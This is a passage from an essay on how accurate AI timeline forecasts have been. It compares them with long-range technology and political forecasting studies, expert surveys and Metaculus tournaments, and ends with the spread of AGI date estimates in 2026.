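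Optimists may also be more likely to join the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* takes the gap of about two decades between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers as a rough upper limit on this effect. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 had a similar problem. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 64 per cent of the delegates Müller and Bostrom approached at an AGI conference replied, compared with 31 per cent of everyone they approached. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040 among the AGI delegates and 2050 among the most-cited AI authors.

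People chosen for their optimism can still be right. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes this point about the heads of AI companies, who have an obvious interest in short timelines but have also been among the most accurate about recent progress.

### Whether the field was repeatedly over-hyped

In 2016, Muehlhauser found only one period, from 1956 to 1973, in which leading AI researchers widely promised human-level AI within a few decades. He had read histories of the field and tracked down the original texts to examine many people's belief that AI has gone through repeated cycles of exaggeration and that today's forecasts should therefore be trusted less.

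He still found real optimism in that period after discounting the doctored quotations. Moravec wrote that McCarthy set up Stanford's AI project in 1963 to produce full machine intelligence within ten years, which seemed plausible then. But not everyone was so optimistic. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners for about 15 years until machines could do such thinking alone, but added that this period might last 10 years or 500.

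Historians disagree about when optimism about AI faded. Some date the first "AI winter", a period of falling funding and interest, to about 1973. Others point to 1966, when a critical report led the American government to stop paying for machine translation. Nilsson called the decade from 1975 a boom. But Muehlhauser's sources agree that most researchers had learned to be careful by the mid-1970s.

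Companies then began adopting expert systems, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about narrow programs that could make money. The edited database contains only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated from computing power and had little to do with expert systems. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984 because they feared that inflated expectations would cause one.

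The 1980s can also support the opposite view. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. Patrick Winston, a leading AI researcher, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money was scarce the field had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Even if nobody had promised human-level AI, investors could still lose money on exaggerated claims about narrower systems, such as a program that was supposed to outperform any doctor.

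The count of three predictions is also weak evidence, as Muehlhauser's own work shows. He came across suitable forecasts that the database lacked, and he found that 46 of its 65 entries came from just three sets of people:

- 5 from the earliest AI scientists
- 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them through the same mailing lists
- 23 from Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012

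MIRI had close ties to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews, so these predictions were easy for its contractors to find. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an AI Impacts count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, twenty times the number in the edited database.

On this evidence, there was one wave of exaggeration about human-level AI and another, some ten years later, about what companies could sell. The word "repeatedly" is fair if both count, but two waves involving different promises hardly establish a regular cycle.

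Muehlhauser also considered whether he would have believed the optimists at the time. He thought he might well have if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours of study, he thought he would probably have sided with doubters such as Claude Shannon and John Pierce. He acknowledged that he could not be sure, because he could not read the old arguments without knowing what had happened since.

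## How AI forecasts compare with other long-range forecasts

Early AI forecasters missed by decades, but that counts against them only if forecasters in other fields did better. In 2019 Muehlhauser looked for studies that had scored forecasts made ten or more years ahead, on any subject, and learned very little from them. The forecasts were often vague, some were nearly impossible to check, few included probabilities, and hardly any had a baseline for comparison.

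### AI forecasts on the same four tests

The AI forecasts are about as vague as other long-range forecasts. One forecast from 1964 was for "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or just wider use of ordinary ones. RAND's automation panel also made vague forecasts, but only two of its 25 were too vague to score.

AI forecasts are easier to check than most long-range forecasts. Anyone can find out, for example, when a computer beat the world chess champion. The main exception is forecasts of which tasks machines will take over. Forecasts outside AI can be hard to check even when they give a number and a date. Analysts who tried to check a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000 had to decide what counted as a city, and they had to estimate the answer from trends because their sources had no figures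 for that year.

Few AI forecasters before 2009 gave probabilities, and forecasters in other fields were no better. They mostly used words such as "possibly" or "likely", which readers interpret very differently. In 1961 American military chiefs gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but President Kennedy seems to have taken it as encouragement. RAND's 50 and 90 per cent dates were more precise than most forecasts of their time.

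Baselines are missing almost everywhere, though AI does have the crude one of predicting that human-level AI will not arrive by the stated date.

Muehlhauser also paid for a new study of more than 400 long-range forecasts. Its main lesson was that the results depend heavily on the scoring rule. The study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2 per cent of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990, and the true figure was 58.5 per cent. Most people would call that close, but the study marked it wrong because the share had already reached 55 per cent in 1985. Some forecasts of no change received a timing error of zero, although they gave no date for any event. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

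### Three studies that counted hits

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight technical experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was in the top two grades, and about 45 per cent met that standard. The experts gave high ratings to the forecasts of business computers and direct-to-home satellite broadcasts, and their lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

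About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computing performance was already rising steadily in 1967 and costs were falling steadily, so forecasters could simply extend those trends.

Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list of a hundred "very likely" innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considered a weaker reading but rejected it because they also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means chances between about 17 and 83 per cent, so each "very likely" innovation should have had a better than 83 per cent chance. "True" artificial intelligence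 was on the second list, so Kahn and Wiener thought it less likely by 2000 than hibernation, which was on the first.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a larger and more varied sample. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the research began as a project for the US Defense Department that checked 310 forecasts. A 2012 extension took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them. A forecast counted as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30 per cent of the predicted wait, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. About 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of those for 11 years or more.

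Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much better result. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

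| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 | judges rated it good and in time | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | at least 310 | 1 to 10 | event within 30% of the predicted wait | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | same sample | 11 or more | event within 30% of the predicted wait | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 29 | the technology existed anywhere by 2020 | average score 76% |

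Most of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti gave a forecast full marks if the technology existed in any country by 2020, even if it had arrived in 1998 or no army had bought it. They dropped vague statements and treated "X is possible if research goes well" as "X will be available". They also published two years before the forecasts came due, and did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed. Their result is good evidence that well-informed people can predict what kinds of technology engineers will build, but weak evidence that they can predict the timing.

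Fye and colleagues' criterion for a successful forecast is equivalent to a wait ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. Turing's forecast about conversation fails with a ratio of 1.5, RAND's IQ machine with 2.3 and the chess forecast with 4. The AGI-09 respondents' date for the Turing test was too late and fails with 0.5. These failures are not unusual, since 86 per cent of the long-range forecasts in the sample also failed.

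RAND's automation panel also compares quite well with Kahn and Wiener. The panel gave each event a 50 per cent chance of happening by a certain date, and between 29 and 38 per cent did. The gap between confidence and results was much larger for Kahn and Wiener, who were right about 45 per cent of the time on forecasts they considered at least 83 per cent likely.

The early AI forecasters compare badly in one respect, because Simon, Good and Minsky all predicted dates that were too early, whereas Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasters overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it. Part of this difference may be artificial, because any study that measures how long events took to happen leaves out events that have still not happened.

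### Experts on whether, trends on when

Fye and colleagues examined nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the number of years ahead had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasters who used quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, were the most accurate overall and on timing. Experts made the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, but they were worse at predicting when.

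Simon and Newell's chess forecast, which was right about the event but thirty years too early, fits this pattern well. So does Hans Moravec's forecast of when hardware would become cheap, which extended a trend and was roughly accurate.

The comparison does not prove that quantitative methods make forecasts more accurate. People tend to use these methods where good data exist, which is for things that change smoothly, such as the price of chips. Trend lines might not have improved the same forecasters' predictions about hibernation. Forecasts about computers and robotics were also more accurate than those about other technologies, though the researchers could not explain why from their data. New Space Economy reports that six of the eight forecasting methods beat random guessing, but Muehlhauser does not find the study's model of a random guess convincing.

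### How the error in a trend grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock, and that shocks are permanent, so a bad year shifts the whole future path. The forecaster measures the average change over the past *m* years and extends it *τ* years ahead. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, then

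expected squared error = *K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term in the last bracket, *τ*, comes from the new shocks, whose variances add up year by year. The second, *τ*²/*m*, comes from error in the estimated slope, which takes the forecast further from the truth the longer the trend is extended. The fraction (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) allows for having to estimate *K* as well, and matters only when *m* is small.

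Solar panels are their worked example. Panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Over the previous 33 years the logarithm of the price had fallen by 0.10 a year, with shocks of about 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the central forecast is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15

and the typical error in the logarithm is

0.15 × √(32/30 × (17 + 17²/33)) ≈ 0.79

An error of 0.79 means a price about 2.2 times too high or too low. But good and bad years tend to come in runs, and allowing for this raises the typical error to 1.03, or a factor of 2.8. The 95 per cent range then runs from about 2 cents to about $1.18 a watt, and there is a 5 per cent chance that panels will be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. By 2025 Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for about 10 cents a watt, so prices had fallen much faster than the trend but were still within the range.

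Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting from many past dates, using only the data available at each date. They made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead for 53 technologies, including transistors, plastics and Japanese beer. After they allowed for runs of good and bad years, the errors grew much as the formula predicts as the forecasts looked further ahead. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

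They had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no clear decline, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave nuclear power out, and for several decades experts underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three. The formula is therefore a good guide for someone who already knows that a technology is one whose costs fall.

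Wright's law, which says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, is a more complicated forecasting method than extending the cost trend over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law did only slightly better, and that the two methods usually missed in the same direction.

The formula also helps explain why forecasters did well on computers. Dividing an error in the logarithm of price by its yearly rate of change gives the error in years. The logarithm of transistor prices fell by 0.50 a year, with shocks of 0.24. Over twenty years, the typical error in the date at which transistors reach a given price is about three and a half years. For solar panels it is nearly twelve years, because their prices fall more slowly and so take longer to offset a series of upward shocks.

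Trends in AI itself have much shorter records. Twenty years ahead, the typical error is about 2.4 times as large for a forecast based on five yearly changes as for one based on 33. Even a perfect forecast of computing prices would not show how much computing human-level AI needs, and estimating that was the weak step in the brain-based forecasts.

### Tetlock's experts and the longer run

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts avoids most of the faults Muehlhauser complained of. The experts and a comparison group of non-experts forecast outcomes such as whether a governing party would keep its majority or whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same.

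| Forecasts | Average gap between probability and outcome | Share of variation predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

The percentages are converted from the scores that Muehlhauser reproduces. The "non-experts" were mostly specialists answering questions about a region they had not studied, and they did as well as the experts on long-term questions. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". That description had led Muehlhauser to expect a much steeper fall than the scores show. But "long-term" in this study usually meant three to five years, so the table does not support any forecast for thirty years ahead.

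Tetlock's next project, a forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies, mostly used questions that closed within six months. Its best participants, whom he called superforecasters, were roughly as accurate a year before a question closed as they were four months before. Ordinary participants did about as well as a coin toss a year before closing. This suggests that superforecasters' accuracy might last well beyond a year, but the tournament could not test this.

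Some of the original political forecasts ran for 25 years, and Tetlock and several colleagues published the results in 2023. Experts had made these forecasts in 1988 and 1997, giving probabilities for slow-moving changes. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. So some forecasts made decades ahead are informative, though specialists' forecasts may be informative on one question and not on another that sounds just as difficult.

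This evidence applies only partly to human-level AI. Dozens of countries might build a nuclear bomb, so an evaluator can compare many forecasts with outcomes, and a forecaster can start from how often countries have built one before. Human-level AI will arrive only once, if it arrives at all, so a forecaster has no such frequency to use. An evaluator can still learn whether a forecaster is generally well calibrated, which is useful, but good calibration on elections does not mean that a forecaster understands machine learning.

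### Surveys and tournaments since 2010

AI forecasters of the past decade have fixed several of the old faults. They usually give probabilities and write down in advance how the answer will be decided. When a question is hard to word exactly, they can name judges. For a question on whether a disputed kind of nuclear reactor would work by the end of 2018, the forecasting site Metaculus named two people to decide and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed. Simon could also have named judges to decide whether machines could do "any work a man can do".

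In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. Alexander graded the answers in 2023, with the help of judges, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six milestones had come later than the median forecast and six earlier. Only the computer game *Angry Birds*, at which people still beat machines, had missed its 90 per cent range. The researchers had expected AI to write history essays in 2023, and it began to write good ones that year.

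Grace repeated the questions with a mostly new group in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts were very inaccurate. Nine milestones arrived before the median forecast date and none after it, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90 per cent range. Some had already been reached when she asked. For example, the researchers expected a program to beat leading poker professionals in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey, although the median forecasts had been four to ten years.

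Alexander suspects that respondents were partly choosing a number of years that sounded right for a task of that difficulty. If they had done only this, every date would have been six years later in the second survey than in the first, whereas dates they had fixed in mind would not have changed. The median date moved three years. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts succeeded partly by luck, because "about six years" happened to be right in 2016 but was far too long in 2022.

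The question's wording mattered even more for human-level AI. The 2016 group gave a median date of 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. When Grace asked about every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2138.

The 2016 answers look worse in late 2026 than they did when Alexander graded them. The researchers expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in 2051. In 2025, a Chinese company's model scored 118 out of 120 on a past Putnam exam, well above the best human score. The researchers expected AI to prove new theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, which was forty years too late if Claude's share in the Riemann proof is large enough to count. But they expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans in 2021 or 2022, which was too early.

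In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament of 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money as an incentive for accuracy. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts did not tend to be too high or too low. But forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, though that could be chance.

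The forecasters only narrowly beat chance. They averaged 0.70 on a scale where spreading one's probability evenly scores zero, while the average for similar questions across the site was 2.17. Prieto warns that some of the questions had little to do with AI. Forecasters had to predict a ranking of supercomputers, many of which run physical simulations, and the number of papers in a given six months depends on conference deadlines.

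A second comparison uses a proper baseline, Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives it a (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of happening next time. Alexander reports that Metaculus beat this rule on 56 questions about AI, but its margin was only about 70 per cent of its margin on all subjects. AI may be harder to forecast than elections, or the site's questions about AI may have been harder.

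In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to set up, ran a forecasting tournament between superforecasters and specialists. In 2025 it compared the first answers with what had happened. Three of the questions were about the AI benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages).

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Chance specialists had given it | Chance superforecasters had given it |
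|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21% | 9% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 44% | 20% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | 9% | 2% |

Both groups were too cautious, especially the superforecasters. The same improvement in language models drove all four results, so they are not independent. Still, knowledge of the field seems to have helped forecasters here, as it did with nuclear weapons.

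The institute also began surveying a standing panel of AI experts in 2025. The median member gave AI about a 20 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and according to Levent Alpöge, the November 2026 proof easily meets the condition. Like the benchmark results, this suggests that forecasters underestimated AI progress, though one such event does not refute a forecast of 20 per cent.

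### Too slow on benchmarks, too fast on general AI

Forecasters in the 1960s overestimated progress toward general AI, while those in the 2020s underestimated progress on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed, narrow test, and companies can work directly on raising their scores. General AI needs many abilities at once, including some that nobody has a good test for.

Suppose general AI needs ten abilities, each with an 80 per cent chance of arriving by some date. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten arrive by then is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Somebody who gives each ability a 50 per cent chance, and general AI 50 per cent as well, is too pessimistic about the abilities and far too optimistic about general AI. Real abilities are not independent, since one method can deliver several together, so the true figure would be higher than 11 per cent, but the same person can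 still easily make both mistakes.

Benchmark scores also mislead people because they don't rise in a straight line. If a system gets 5 per cent of the questions right and its ratio of right to wrong answers triples every year, its yearly scores will be 5, 14, 32, 59, 81 and 93 per cent. A forecaster who sees only the first two scores and draws a straight line through them will expect 48 per cent in the last year. Something like this happened with the MATH benchmark. In 2021, when the best score was about 7 per cent, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for a forecasting contest. The median forecast for June 2022 was 13 per cent, and the actual score was 50 per cent.

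Forecasters also underestimated the inputs to AI systems, particularly improvements in algorithms, as Ajeya Cotra did in 2020. If survey respondents always expect transformative AI to be the same number of years away, their forecasts will lag behind when progress speeds up. This explains the 2022 survey better than the forecasts of the 1960s.

None of this applies to robots or to the economy. The 2016 researchers' forecast for laundry was too early, and the Metaculus forecasters' estimates of economic measures were, if anything, too high. Prieto thinks the results are consistent with benchmark scores rising surprisingly fast and effects outside the laboratory lagging behind, though most of his questions had deadlines before or very soon after ChatGPT's release.

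### The spread of dates in 2026

Metaculus has two long-running questions on when general AI will arrive. The easier one is about a system that can pass an American college entrance test, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one is about a system that can answer expert questions on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a model from a kit. Both systems must also pass a Turing test. In July 2026 the site's forecasters expected the first system in August 2028 and the second in October 2032.

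| Who | What they are dating | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, September 2026 | AGI, without a definition | already here |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | easier general system | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | harder general system | 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 |

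The last two forecasts in the table were made earliest, and researchers might well give earlier dates now. Both come from the same survey, so the wording of the question accounts for much of the spread in the table. The two Metaculus dates are only four years apart, but the harder question includes a task for a robot, and the 2016 researchers were too optimistic about that kind of task.
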